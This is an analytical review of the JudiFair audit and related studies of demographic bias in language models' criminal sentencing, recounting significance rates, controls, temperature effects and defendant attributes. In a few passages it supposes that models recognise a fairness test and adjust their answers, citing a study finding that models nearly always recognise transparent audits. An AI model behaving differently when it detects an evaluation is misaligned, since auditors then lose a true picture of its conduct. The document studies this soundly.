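Repeating identical prompts would not be a sufficient control. In a second medical experiment, Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of an edit, a question and a model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. In 12 of those 14, however, the effect was not clearly larger than that of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text. Matching the share matters because, on one question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases altered more of the text.

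Yang and colleagues also revisited DiscrimEval, an earlier audit of demographic bias in high-stakes decisions, using two Llama models. None of its 14 demographic contrasts had an effect distinguishable from that of a paraphrase of the same size. This doesn't prove the models were unbiased. A paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning of a text, which makes the test too strict, and the second medical experiment had only 100 patient descriptions.

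The criticism weakens inconsistency as a measure more than it weakens the regression. If a model's output varies randomly with wording, some prison sentences get longer and others shorter, and these changes largely cancel out over a thousand cases, but a bias does not. A directional effect can be real even if it rarely changes the final answer. Yang and colleagues found, for example, that making the person female in short biographies of professors and nurses consistently lowered the odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor", although it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

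But those biographies express gender in many different ways, whereas JudiFair uses one fixed sentence for each value. If something about that sentence increases the prison term in every case, averaging won't remove the effect. For example, "Defendant has the saving of a million yuan" adds a large sum of money to the file. Theft and fraud carry longer terms when the sums are larger, and a model might confuse the defendant's savings with the sum involved in the crime. Rich defendants would then get longer prison terms for a reason that has little to do with attitudes to wealth. Expressing wealth in several ways, some without a number, would show whether the coefficient stays about the same.

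Many of the trigger sentences would also look strange in a court file. A Chinese judgment may include the defendant's Han ethnicity, but it is unlikely to include "Defendant is homosexual" or the fact that the judge has no savings. Because the prompt instructs the model to assume that any sentencing factor not mentioned in the case does not exist, a model might infer that the facts that are mentioned are there for a reason. A model trained to avoid discrimination might instead recognise a fairness test and adjust its answer. The comparison sentence, "Defendant is heterosexual", is just as unnatural, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. "Case is heard by primary people's court", however, is ordinary. Since most of the strange sentences are about people, some of the difference between demographic and non-demographic labels could be a reaction to how strange the sentences are.

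Another flaw probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues write that they tell the model to prefer the trigger sentence when the case file contradicts it. In their published wording, however, only the labels for the place, season and time of the crime include such an instruction ("this one shall prevail"). "Defendant is female" has none, even if the file later mentions the defendant's wife. The instruction draws attention to the crime's setting, while a model may disregard a statement about gender that the rest of the file contradicts. Both effects would make the crime-setting labels look stronger relative to the personal ones, so this flaw can't explain why demographic labels appear more biasing.

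Contradictions in the case file could still distort individual results. Most criminal defendants are men, so the female version of a case will conflict with the rest of the file more often than the male version. Some of the coefficient for women may be the model's response to a confusing case.

### Running the test on another model

Anyone with access to a model can repeat the procedure without writing code by using JustEva, the toolkit by Xue and colleagues. The user enters the model's name, address and temperature on a web page. The software sends the JudiFair cases to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, runs the regressions in the statistics package Stata, and returns charts and spreadsheets with the three measures.

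Xue and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on GLM 4, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5. Their results match those of the original audit exactly, including the inconsistency to three decimal places. A fresh run would probably have produced slightly different numbers, even at a temperature of 0, so they most likely reused the original answers rather than replicating the audit independently.

JustEva accepts new labels, so users could add the missing controls. One control label would use the same text for both of its values, so its inconsistency would measure the model's randomness. Another would state one neutral fact in two ways, such as "The defendant attended the trial" and "The defendant was present at the trial". If this rewording changed as many of the model's sentencing decisions as changing the defendant's gender did, the inconsistency for gender would not be evidence that the model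 was responding to gender.

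## How large the difference between the two kinds is

Hu and colleagues tested 15 models at a temperature of 0, and the average model had 26 biased labels out of 65. The totals ranged from 12 for LFM 40B MoE to 39 for Phi 4, and only LFM 40B MoE's result could easily be due to chance. All of the models except DeepSeek R1 32B also had significant imbalanced inaccuracy. A sixteenth model, DeepSeek V3, ran only at a temperature of 1.

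The paper is less clear about average inconsistency. Its text gives "over 15%" and then around 18%, but the 15 figures in its results table average 20.6%. Two models, DeepSeek R1 32B and LFM 40B MoE, change their sentence in more than half of cases, while no other model does so in more than 22%. Removing both lowers the average to 15%, and removing only one lowers it to 18%, so the text may be based on earlier versions of the table. The median, 17%, better represents a typical model.

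The newest of these models dates from January 2025, so all of them are now old. To save money and cover more systems, Hu and colleagues chose mostly small or mid-sized models that do not reason at length before answering. Although the results are good evidence about that generation, they are weak evidence about the models a court might buy today. The toolkit by Xue and colleagues makes it easy to repeat the audit on current models.

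### Recounting the results by category

In the abstract of their published paper, Hu and colleagues report "notably more pronounced biases on demographic labels". They add in the results section that the gap between demographic and non-demographic labels is much larger than the gap between procedure and substance labels. Across the 15 models, 40% of procedure labels and 39% of substance labels are significant.

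The paper's summary tables divide labels only into substance and procedure, and it reports no statistical test of the difference between demographic and non-demographic labels. Two of the labels it identifies as most biased, court level and pretrial restrictions on liberty, are non-demographic.

The appendix lists the significant coefficients (p below 0.1) for each model at a temperature of 0, and the lists are complete for eleven models. Each model has 49 demographic and 16 non-demographic labels, which gives 539 and 176 pairs of a model and a label across the eleven. At least one contrast is significant in 244 of the demographic pairs (45%) and 65 of the non-demographic pairs (37%).

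On average, demographic labels are significant more often than the others, by eight percentage points, but the gap varies a lot between models. In GLM 4 Flash, 55% of demographic labels are significant, compared with 25% of the others. In Qwen2.5 72B, the figures are 43% and 56%. Demographic labels have the higher rate in seven models and the lower rate in four (GLM 4, both Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek R1 32B). If the eleven models are treated as a sample, the standard error of the average gap is about five points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one of nearly 20 points.

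All four exceptions come from Chinese developers, and GLM 4 Flash is the only other Chinese model among the eleven. Across the five Chinese models, 42% of demographic labels and 45% of non-demographic labels are significant, compared with 48% and 30% for the other six. Perhaps models that were trained on more Chinese judgments respond more to Chinese court procedure. But three of the five are Qwen models or derived from one, so the five are closer to three independent cases. The pattern also comes from a recount, so it needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

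The lists for GLM 4, GLM 4 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B each contain 31 biased labels, but the summary for a temperature of 0 gives 27, 26 and 26. All the extra labels are procedural. The longer lists match the summary for a temperature of 1, so the rows for these three models may come from a different run. Leaving out these models changes the rates to 43% and 37%, which narrows the gap slightly.

### Labels with several values

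Part of the gap arises because labels with more than one contrast are more likely to be flagged by chance. Of the 49 demographic labels, 23 have two or three contrasts. Of the 16 non-demographic labels, only court level (two) and the season of the crime (three) have more than one. This difference would produce a gap of about three percentage points even if no label had an effect.

The effect is larger when many contrasts are significant. Suppose that every contrast, of either kind, has a 35% chance of being significant, and that the contrasts are independent. A label with $k$ contrasts is then significant with probability

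$$1-(1-0.35)^k$$

which is 35% for one contrast, 58% for two and 73% for three. Applying these rates to the actual mix of labels predicts that 47% of demographic labels and 39% of non-demographic ones will be significant. That is a gap of eight points, the same as the observed one, from a calculation in which the two kinds are equally biasing.

In the eleven lists, about 295 of 847 demographic contrasts and 74 of 209 non-demographic contrasts are significant, or 35% in both cases. Counted this way, there is no difference between the two kinds.

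Another way to correct for labels with multiple values is to compare only those with a single contrast, of which 26 are demographic and 14 non-demographic. The gap remains, with 42% of the demographic labels significant and 34% of the others. The two corrections disagree because the contrasts of demographic labels with several values are significant relatively rarely. Religion, for example, has three contrasts for each of five people, and most of them are not significant. For court level, a large share of the contrasts are significant. Counting contrasts gives religion a lot of weight, while the single-contrast comparison drops both labels.

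Neither correction is obviously right, since counting labels shows whether a model responds to religion at all, while counting contrasts shows how often a given change of wording matters.

### Whose characteristics matter

The demographic total also conceals large differences between the people whom the labels describe.

| What the label describes | Labels | Significant results in eleven models | Rate |
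|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8 | 66 of 88 | 75% |
| Defendant | 11 | 56 of 121 | 46% |
| Prosecutor | 8 | 36 of 88 | 41% |
| Victim | 11 | 47 of 121 | 39% |
| Defence lawyer | 11 | 39 of 121 | 32% |
| **All demographic** | **49** | **244 of 539** | **45%** |
| Court and procedure | 13 | 57 of 143 | 40% |
| Place, season and time of the crime | 3 | 8 of 33 | 24% |
| **All non-demographic** | **16** | **65 of 176** | **37%** |

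The judge's characteristics have by far the highest rate. Without them, the demographic rate falls to 39%, two points above the non-demographic rate. In the single-contrast comparison, excluding them lowers the demographic rate from 42% to 37%, compared with 34% for non-demographic attributes. When each contrast is counted separately, the order reverses, with 30% of the remaining demographic contrasts significant compared with 35% of the non-demographic ones.

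Removing the strongest group from only one side is a little unfair, since court level could equally be removed from the other, and the judge's age and religion are clearly demographic. But readers are likely to take "demographic bias in sentencing" to mean that models punish some kinds of defendant more than others, when most of the headline gap comes from facts about the judge.

Defendant labels are still significant more often than non-demographic ones (46% versus 37%). The gap narrows to six percentage points when they are compared only with court and procedure labels. These differences give the claim some support as it applies to discrimination against defendants, but much less than "notably more pronounced" implies.

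### How widespread, how large and in which direction

Besides the number of significant results, the two kinds of label can be compared by how many models share each bias. Of the 49 demographic labels, 21 (43%) have a significant effect in at least six of the eleven models, compared with four of the 16 non-demographic labels (25%). All eight of the judge's characteristics meet this threshold, and without them the demographic share is 32%. The most widespread effects are those of the judge's age, the judge's political background and the level of the court, each significant in ten models. The defence lawyer's nationality and household registration have no significant effect in any model.

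The sizes of the effects are harder to compare. The median absolute coefficient in the lists is about 0.037 for demographic contrasts and 0.032 for non-demographic ones. On a three-year sentence, they amount to about 1.4 and 1.2 months, so the typical demographic effect is about six days larger.

These medians include only significant coefficients, so both overstate the typical effect of a label. In a noisier model, an effect must be larger to be significant. The smallest listed effect is 0.013 for Phi 4 and about 0.037 for LFM 7B, so LFM 7B may well have many smaller, unlisted biases. The medians could also differ simply because one kind has more of its significant results in the noisier models.

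The 40 labels with a single contrast allow a fuller comparison. The paper's colour charts give a coefficient for each label and model, shaded by significance. For labels with several contrasts, the charts show only the contrast with the lowest p-value, so including them would again favour the demographic side.

The selection problem hardly affects very large effects, because they would be significant in almost any model. The claim by Hu and colleagues is better supported among these effects. Seventeen demographic coefficients exceed 0.1, a change of roughly 10% or more in the sentence, but no non-demographic coefficient does. This count leaves out age, because its coefficients describe a change in a number and not a switch between two values. If the two kinds had the same rate of large effects, four or five of the 209 non-demographic contrasts should have exceeded 0.1.

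Eight of the 17 extreme effects concern the defendant, and the other nine concern the lawyers and the judge. The most extreme comes from LFM 7B, which gives sentences about 40% shorter when the judge has no savings. This looks more like a malfunction than a prejudice, but it is still a demographic effect. The typical significant effect is about equally large for both kinds of label, but the extreme ones are demographic.

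The direction of the bias is more consistent for court level than for the defendant's gender. All ten models that respond to court level give longer sentences in a high court than in a primary court. Of the eight models that respond to the defendant's gender, five are harsher on women and three on men.

For labels with a single contrast, the share of significant coefficients that have their label's more common sign is about 79% for demographic labels and 89% for non-demographic ones. Random signs would give around 70% for both, because the more common sign always covers at least half of the cases. Models that respond to a fact about the court therefore tend to move the sentence in the same direction, while the direction is less consistent for facts about people.

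Whether models agree on the direction of a bias affects how much harm it would do. Disagreement between models would not protect defendants if every court used the same one. If courts used different models, a group that one model treats harshly might get lighter sentences from another, while defendants tried in higher courts would get longer sentences nearly everywhere. Hu and colleagues conclude that demographic attributes "consistently trigger" stronger biases, but demographic labels do worst on consistency of direction.

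### Why a higher temperature seems to reduce bias

Twelve models ran at temperatures 0 and 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased their average inconsistency from about 23% to 68% and lowered their average number of biased labels from 25.7 to 14.8. The number of biased labels fell in eleven of the twelve models, most steeply in Phi 4, from 39 to 12. It rose from 12 to 13 in LFM 40B MoE, which was already extremely inconsistent at 0.

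Chance alone would flag about nine labels, so at a temperature of 1 the average model has only six more flagged labels than a fair model would. This small gap is not by itself a reason for courts to raise the temperature.

The drop is probably due mainly to a loss of statistical power. Suppose a model adds 3% to the sentences of unemployed defendants, and the standard error of this estimate is 1%. The effect is three standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 0.003. If extra randomness in the answers doubles the standard error to 2%, the same effect is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the p-value rises to about 0.13. The label is then no longer counted as significant, although the model still adds 3% to unemployed defendants' sentences on average and now also varies those sentences more at random.

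Hu and colleagues write in their conclusion that randomness "may reduce bias", which is a different claim from their earlier suggestion that it hides bias. A researcher could recover the lost statistical power by averaging several answers to each version of a case. If random answers have doubled the standard error, averaging four answers per version would bring it roughly back to its original size.

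Some of the reduction could still be real. At a temperature of 0, a model gives its most probable answer, so a tiny change in the probabilities can have a large effect. For example, a model might assign a probability of 51% to a sentence of 24 months and 49% to one of 36 months. If the word "unemployed" reverses the two probabilities, the sentence rises by a year at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model draws its answer at random according to these probabilities, so the average sentence rises by only about a week.

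Over a thousand cases, many such jumps will cancel out or never occur, but not always, because models tend to output round numbers such as 24 and 36 months. The number of significant labels falls under both explanations, but comparing the coefficients at the two temperatures would distinguish them. If bias is merely hidden, the coefficients should stay about the same while their standard errors grow. If the higher temperature softens the jumps, the coefficients themselves should shrink.

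### Model size, release date and country

Hu and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of biased labels and a model's release date (p = 0.659), its size or the country of its developer. Newer models seemed slightly less inconsistent, but this was not significant either (p = 0.239).

These results are too weak to show that progress in models doesn't reduce bias. The release dates span just over a year. With 15 models, a correlation must be about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss a moderate improvement. The number of significant biases is also a poor measure of progress, because a newer model that answers more consistently could have more significant biases even if they are smaller.

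There is even less evidence about model size, because only eleven of the models tested at a temperature of 0 have a published number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. These eleven range from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were somewhat more inconsistent (p = 0.084), but this trend seems to depend on two models, DeepSeek R1 32B and LFM 40B MoE, which are both fairly large and extremely inconsistent. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest of the eleven, has an inconsistency of only 14%. DeepSeek V3 is much larger, at 671 billion parameters, but it has no result at a temperature of 0.

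The raw numbers are consistent with the null result for country, as the five Chinese models average 26.0 biased labels and the ten others 25.7. The two groups could still differ in the kinds of bias they show, as the split between demographic and procedural labels suggests.

Hu and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 32B, an audited model trained to reason before answering, did not have significantly fewer fairness problems than the rest. It had 22 biased labels, a little below average, but its inconsistency was far higher than that of any other model except LFM 40B MoE. This is very weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it comes from a single small model from January 2025 that had to give its final answer without explanation.

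### What a direct test would look like

A better comparison would estimate the effect of the label's type in one model, using every coefficient whether or not it is significant. Because the direction varies, the outcome has to measure how far a coefficient is from zero. Simply squaring the coefficients would reward noise, since a label with no effect still has a coefficient slightly above or below zero. Subtracting the squared standard error removes this excess on average:

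$$\hat\alpha_{lm}^{\,2}-\widehat{\text{SE}}_{lm}^{\,2}=\mu_m+\delta\,\text{Demographic}_l+u_l+\varepsilon_{lm}$$

Here $\hat\alpha_{lm}$ is the estimated effect of label $l$ in language model $m$, and $\widehat{\text{SE}}_{lm}$ is its standard error. $\mu_m$ allows some language models to be more biased than others, and $u_l$ lets each label have its own strength. $\text{Demographic}_l$ equals 1 for a demographic label and 0 otherwise. $\delta$ is the number of interest, because a clearly positive value means that demographic labels have larger effects on average, and a value close to zero means that they don't.

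For example, if a label has no real effect and its coefficient has a standard error of 0.02, the squared coefficient will average 0.0004. Subtracting the squared standard error brings that average to zero.

The formula can't correct for differences in the test cases, so the labels would have to match in other ways. Each should have two values. The trigger sentences should be about equally long and equally ordinary in a court file, and either all or none should include an instruction to disregard contradictory facts. A separate term for labels about the judge would show whether $\delta$ depends on them. Neutral paraphrases, as a third type of label, would give both kinds a common baseline.

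Even then, the small number of labels would limit the precision of the estimate. If the existing labels are treated as a sample of all the irrelevant facts researchers could have tested, the eight-point gap has a standard error of about 6.5 points. More court documents would hardly reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 16 non-demographic labels, some with strong effects and some with almost none. Halving the standard error would take roughly four times as many labels of each kind. Starting with non-demographic labels would take less work. Another 50 of them, such as the length of the indictment or the name of the court building, would also show whether court level is typical of procedural facts or an outlier.

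## Gender, age, wealth and sexual orientation of the defendant

Hu and colleagues list the significant coefficients on JudiFair's eleven defendant labels for twelve models. Eleven of these models have complete lists. The list for the twelfth, Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, is incomplete but includes all the defendant labels. The table converts the coefficients for five attributes into changes to a three-year sentence. A model "reacts" if the p-value is below 0.1, the audit's threshold.

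| Defendant described as | Compared with | Models that react (of 12) | Longer sentence | Shorter sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having no savings | Having a million yuan | 9 | 1 model (3.1 months) | 8 models (0.7 to 4.4 months) |
| Female | Male | 9 | 6 models (1.5 to 4.2 months) | 3 models (1.0 to 1.6 months) |
| From an ethnic minority | Han Chinese | 8 | 2 models (0.6 to 1.4 months) | 6 models (2.1 to 4.8 months) |
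| Homosexual or bisexual | Heterosexual | 6 | 4 models (0.5 to 1.9 months) | 2 models (0.5 to 1.0 months) |
| Older | Younger | 3 | 3 models (unit not stated) | None |

### Wealth

Hu and colleagues report that the defendant's wealth has a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, although they ran 15 at a temperature of 0. In the table, wealth affects the sentence in nine of twelve models, and eight of those give the shorter sentence to the defendant with no savings. The reduction ranges from 1.8% in Qwen2.5 72B to 12% in Mistral NeMo, with a median of about 5.6%, or two months off a three-year sentence. LFM 7B instead adds about 8% to the poor defendant's sentence. It also cuts sentences by about 40% when the judge has no savings, so its responses to wealth are unusual in general.

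Like most of the models, Amazon's two Nova models probably give the defendant without savings a shorter sentence. Their prediction errors are smaller for that defendant, by 2.6 months in Nova Lite and 3.8 months in Nova Micro. Since the models mostly sentence too harshly, a smaller error usually means a shorter sentence.

The comparison is with a defendant who has a million yuan in savings, so the difference may not reflect leniency towards the poor. The models may treat a poor thief like any other thief and a rich one more harshly. A third version of each case, with no mention of savings, would separate leniency towards the poor from harshness towards the rich.

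The other wealth labels partly test whether the models treat the million yuan as proceeds of the crime. When the victim has no savings, six of the twelve models give a shorter sentence and two a longer one, so a million yuan tends to lengthen the sentence whether it belongs to the defendant or the victim. When the judge has no savings, the pattern reverses, with six of the eleven models that have complete lists giving a longer sentence and two a shorter one. The models therefore don't simply add months whenever a large sum appears in the file. They could still be treating the defendant's or the victim's money as proceeds of the crime, which is less likely with the judge's money.

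Few other experiments vary anything close to a defendant's wealth. In *Bias or Justice?*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) wrote Polish indictments for the theft of a smartphone from a shopping mall. Security staff stop the defendant about 50 metres from the entrance, the phone is returned undamaged, and he confesses, saying he couldn't afford one. In one of their three experiments, they varied the defendant's education, along with the matching job and wage, and asked Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, for a verdict.

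Defendants with a law degree received sentences of 5.3 months on average, those with vocational training 6.5, those with an economics degree 7.4 and those with a secondary technical education 8.0. The two groups of graduates presumably earned the most, yet they received the shortest and the second-longest sentences, so sentence length shows no clear trend with income. Only two differences were significant, both involving the law graduates (p = 0.011 against secondary technical education and 0.03 against economics). Neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0083.

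The excuse is a further complication because its plausibility depends on the defendant's income. A warehouse worker on the minimum wage may well be unable to afford a smartphone, but the same claim from a well-paid economist looks like a lie, which could reasonably lead a model to a harsher decision.

Unemployment is another rough indicator of poverty. *Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models and found that the defendant's occupation had little influence on sentences, except in Fuzimingcha, a Chinese legal model that gave unemployed defendants disproportionately short terms. In JudiFair, only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B change the sentence when the defendant is unemployed, shortening it by 5% and 3% respectively. The direction agrees with the wealth results, but the evidence is thin. According to Hu and colleagues, the 2024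 study used only 11 judicial documents.

### Gender

Gender affects nine models, as many as wealth does, but the direction of the effect varies. Six models give women longer sentences than men. The increase is about 11% for Gemini Flash 1.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, 8% for Mistral NeMo, 7% for DeepSeek R1 32B, 6% for GLM 4 Flash and 4% for Gemini Flash 1.5 8B. The other three give women shorter sentences, by about 4% for Qwen2.5 72B and about 3% for Phi 4 and GLM 4.

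In their main text, however, Hu and colleagues write that women are "generally treated more leniently" where gender matters, and they cite research on human jurors with the same result. Their own coefficients have the opposite sign in two thirds of the models that react to gender.

Closely related models can have opposite gender biases. Qwen2.5 7B is harsher on women and Qwen2.5 72B is more lenient towards them, and GLM 4 Flash and GLM 4 differ in the same way. A court that relied on an audit of the smaller model in either pair when using the larger one would be wrong about which sex was at a disadvantage.

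No model in the table shows a significant difference between non-binary and male defendants. This would be surprising if the coefficients for women came only from contradictions in the file, because "Defendant is non-binary" also conflicts with a file that describes a man, and is at least as unusual in a Chinese judgment as "Defendant is female". Taken at face value, the results mean that these models treat non-binary defendants like men but treat women differently.

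In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4, a larger model, handled convictions well but that its prison terms depended heavily on the defendant's gender.

Two Polish studies tested the effect of a defendant's gender using invented theft cases. In the study on smartphone theft, Struniawski and colleagues changed the defendant's name and gender but kept everything else the same, including the birth year (1991), the warehouse job and the clean record. They generated 50 to 100 indictments for each group and submitted them to Mixtral 8x7B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The prompt asked for a verdict in Polish but didn't specify a format.

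The second study, *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025), varied gender, the number of children and the value of the stolen item. For gender and children, the researchers combined 50 invented people with two genders and zero to five children, for a total of 600 prompts per model. At a temperature of 0, Llama 2 70B gave 565 usable answers and Mixtral gave 560.

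Both studies compared men and women with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. The test suits sentence lengths, which cluster at round numbers and include a few very long terms.

| Model and study | Men (months) | Women (months) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, first study | 8.86 | 6.58 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first study | 6.00 | 5.85 | 0.182 |
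| Gemma 2 9B, first study | 4.97 | 4.48 | 0.669 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, second study | 7.51 | 6.78 | 0.307 |
| Llama 2 70B, second study | 5.67 | 5.53 | 0.270 |

All five differences favour women, but none is significant at the 5% level, and two come from the same model. The only significant gender difference is in the length of suspension, as Llama 3.3 suspended women's sentences for 20.9 months on average and men's for 23.4 (p = 0.012). This was one of six tests, and the result would not remain significant after correction for multiple testing either.

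The samples were too small to detect effects of the size found in JudiFair, so these null results don't show that the models were fair. In the first study, Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months for identical thefts, with a typical spread of about 6.5 months. A 5% bias on a six-month sentence is 0.3 months. Given that spread, a researcher would need roughly 7,000 sentences for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

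In the abstract of the second study, Struniawski and colleagues stress disparities in the treatment of women with children, but the tests they report compare men with women and families of different sizes, not mothers with fathers. Family size has a small effect in Llama 2, where the average sentence rises from 5.28 months for defendants without children to 5.90 months for those with five (p = 0.007). A human court might do the reverse, since imprisoning a parent also harms the children. In Mixtral, the average falls from 7.90 to 6.14 months, but the differences between family sizes are not significant (p = 0.117).

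The researchers list the value of the stolen item among the facts that shouldn't affect a sentence, but their conclusion calls it legally relevant, and most lawyers would probably agree that a larger theft is more serious. It should therefore affect a model's sentences more than the number of children does, which would have made it a useful benchmark. Unfortunately, Llama 2's results for the two attributes are identical, down to the correlation (0.159), the p-values and the range of average sentences, so one set is presumably a copy of the other. Mixtral's p-value for stolen value (0.409) also fits a test with six groups, the number of family sizes, rather than the ten price levels in the design. With ten groups, the same test statistic would give about 0.83.

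One answer that the researchers discarded is more revealing than the averages, because it is the only one they quote that states a gender rule openly. Instead of a judgment, the model wrote a few lines of computer code that set the sentence at 6 if the defendant was female and at 8 otherwise. The researchers reasonably excluded it because it lacked the form of a legal decision.

### Age

The defendant's age has a significant effect in only three of the twelve models: GLM 4 Flash, Qwen2.5 72B and Phi 4. All three give older defendants longer sentences. By contrast, the judge's age affects ten of the eleven models with complete lists.

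The size of the age effect is unclear because Hu and colleagues don't state the unit. They give "Age" as both the value and the reference, with coefficients of 0.062 for GLM 4 Flash, 0.030 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.019 for Phi 4. These can't be effects per year, because GLM 4 Flash would then give a 74-year-old defendant a sentence about 32 times as long as an 18-year-old's.

The age effect may be per decade, in which case GLM 4 Flash would give a 60-year-old defendant a sentence about 20% longer than a 30-year-old's, or seven and a half extra months on a three-year sentence. If the researchers used the logarithm of age, the difference would be only 4.4%, or about a month and a half. Without the unit, it is unclear whether age is one of the largest defendant effects in this model or one of the smallest.

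A single coefficient may also miss part of the effect, because it measures only whether sentences rise or fall steadily with age. A model might give lighter sentences to both 19-year-olds and 73-year-olds. This mistake is plausible because Chinese law provides for lighter punishment below 18 and from 75, and a model could apply those rules to people just outside those age limits. These reductions would largely cancel out in the regression, but dividing defendants into age bands, such as 18 to 25, 26 to 60 and 61 to 74, would reveal them.

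The audit is therefore least informative about age. Few results were significant, which could mean that the defendant's age doesn't affect most models' decisions, or that it affects them in a way a straight line can't capture.

### Sexual orientation

Six of the twelve models give homosexual or bisexual defendants different sentence lengths from heterosexual ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 show the clearest effects, with sentences 4% to 5% longer for both homosexual and bisexual defendants. GLM 4 Flash gives bisexual defendants sentences about 2% longer, and Gemini Flash 1.5 gives homosexual defendants sentences about 1% longer. Qwen2.5 72B gives bisexual defendants sentences 1% shorter, and DeepSeek R1 32B gives homosexual defendants sentences 3% shorter.

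Each model has two contrasts for this label, or 24 in all. Eight are significant, whereas chance would produce two or three, so some of the effects are probably real. They are small, and the largest adds less than two months to a three-year sentence.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a more recent study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found a gap in the opposite direction. Across 3,236 sentencing recommendations, six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The study also varied the offence, the prompt and the jurisdiction. Prompts that included general legal principles reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

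The two results could both hold, because the studies used different kinds of cases. The gap in the ICML study appeared mainly in scenarios where sexual orientation was relevant to the context. JudiFair adds "Defendant is homosexual" to cases regardless of their content, so the fact is usually unrelated to the events. A model might ignore or slightly penalise the defendant's orientation in an ordinary theft case, but be more lenient when it is relevant.

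The average over six models may also hide disagreement between them. If the ICML researchers had tested only Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4, they might have reported a bias against gay defendants. They had about 540 answers per model, divided among offences, prompts and jurisdictions. JudiFair has up to 3,300 answers per model for this label alone, so it can detect much smaller effects in a single model, but it can't show whether the effect depends on the story.

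Sentences in *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* differed by the defendant's sexual orientation, but none of the explanations mentioned it. This matters when a court relies on a judge to check an AI draft, because the judge sees only one sentence, with reasons about the offence, and cannot know that a heterosexual defendant would have received a longer term. JudiFair can't test whether a model's explanations omit an attribute that affected the sentence, because its prompt forbids explanations.

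### Ethnicity

Ethnicity affects sentencing in eight of the twelve models, and six of them give shorter sentences to defendants from an ethnic minority. These six reductions are among the largest effects for any defendant label, ranging from 5.5% in Gemini Flash 1.5 8B to 13% in Mistral NeMo. GLM 4 and LFM 7B give these defendants sentences that are 2% and 4% longer, but both results are only just significant.

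The six models that are more lenient towards minorities are also the six that are harsher on women. If the two tendencies were independent, there would be a 1 in 924 chance that the same six of the twelve models showed both. Some of the models are related to each other, which makes a chance match somewhat more likely, but the overlap still suggests that the two tendencies are connected.

One possible explanation is that the appendix swaps "female" and "male" for these six models. All nine models that react to gender would then be more lenient towards women, as Hu and colleagues write in their main text. The swap would also explain the missing effect for non-binary defendants, who would actually have been compared with women. These six models would then shorten the sentence whenever the defendant was not a Han man. This is only a conjecture, and there may be a real reason why the same models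 give women longer sentences and minorities shorter ones. Rerunning one of the six on a few hundred cases would settle the question.

Other experiments also tend to find lighter treatment of minorities. In the smartphone study, Struniawski and colleagues compared defendants born in Warsaw with defendants born in cities in the Middle East and Africa. All of them lived in Warsaw and had the same education and work. Gemma 2 sentenced women born abroad to 2.4 months on average and women born in Warsaw to 4.5 (p = 0.006). Men born abroad got 3.7 months and men born in Warsaw 5.0, but the researchers don't list this difference as significant. Llama 3.3 gave both groups similar prison terms, but it suspended the sentences of men born abroad for 16.6 months, compared with 23.4 for men born in Warsaw.

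The same study's results for Mixtral are almost identical to Llama's and conflict with Mixtral's results in the gender experiment, where men born in Warsaw received 8.9 months instead of 6.0. Mixtral's rows are probably a copy of Llama's, which would leave usable evidence on birthplace for two models.

In the mock-jury experiment by Sun and colleagues, the models were biased against White defendants, as the human jurors had been. A language model can thus reproduce a human bias even when it runs in a less expected direction. The models convicted less often than the jurors, in 21% of cases compared with 49%.

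*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) found no demographic bias in five models' decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage, though it didn't cover law. Vohra and Ravikiran sent the models 40,726 requests, in which the applications differed only in the applicant's name. An earlier report on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this pattern held elsewhere.

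None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. To check that the method could detect bias, the researchers planted disparities of known size, and the measured effects followed the planted ones. This check makes the null result much more informative than those of the Polish studies. An applicant's position in the list had as large an effect as any demographic attribute they measured.

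Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always recognise a transparent audit. A name is a fairly subtle cue, but "Defendant is from an ethnic minority" makes the researcher's interest obvious. The models in JudiFair may therefore have recognised the test and adjusted their answers, although most were small models from 2024.

### Which defendant effects hold up

JudiFair's results can also be corrected for multiple tests. With 96 contrasts per model, the simplest correction at the 5% level requires a p-value below about 0.0005. For the defendant's wealth, at least five models have p-values below this threshold, and all five give the poor defendant the shorter sentence. For ethnicity, at least four models do, and all four are more lenient towards minorities.

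At least four models also meet the stricter threshold for gender, which removes the doubt about whether gender matters. The direction of the effect still varies, with Gemini Flash 1.5 and Qwen2.5 7B harsher on women and Qwen2.5 72B and Phi 4 more lenient. For sexual orientation, only Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 meet the threshold, and both give bisexual defendants longer sentences. No model meets it for age.

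Of the four main attributes, only wealth has an effect that is both common and mostly in one direction. Gender effects are just as common but have no agreed direction. Age affects three models, all in the same direction, but three weak results are too few to establish a pattern. Sexual orientation affects half of the models, and the direction varies between models and between studies. The reported results for ethnicity resemble those for wealth, but their suspicious match with the gender results makes the coefficients harder to trust.

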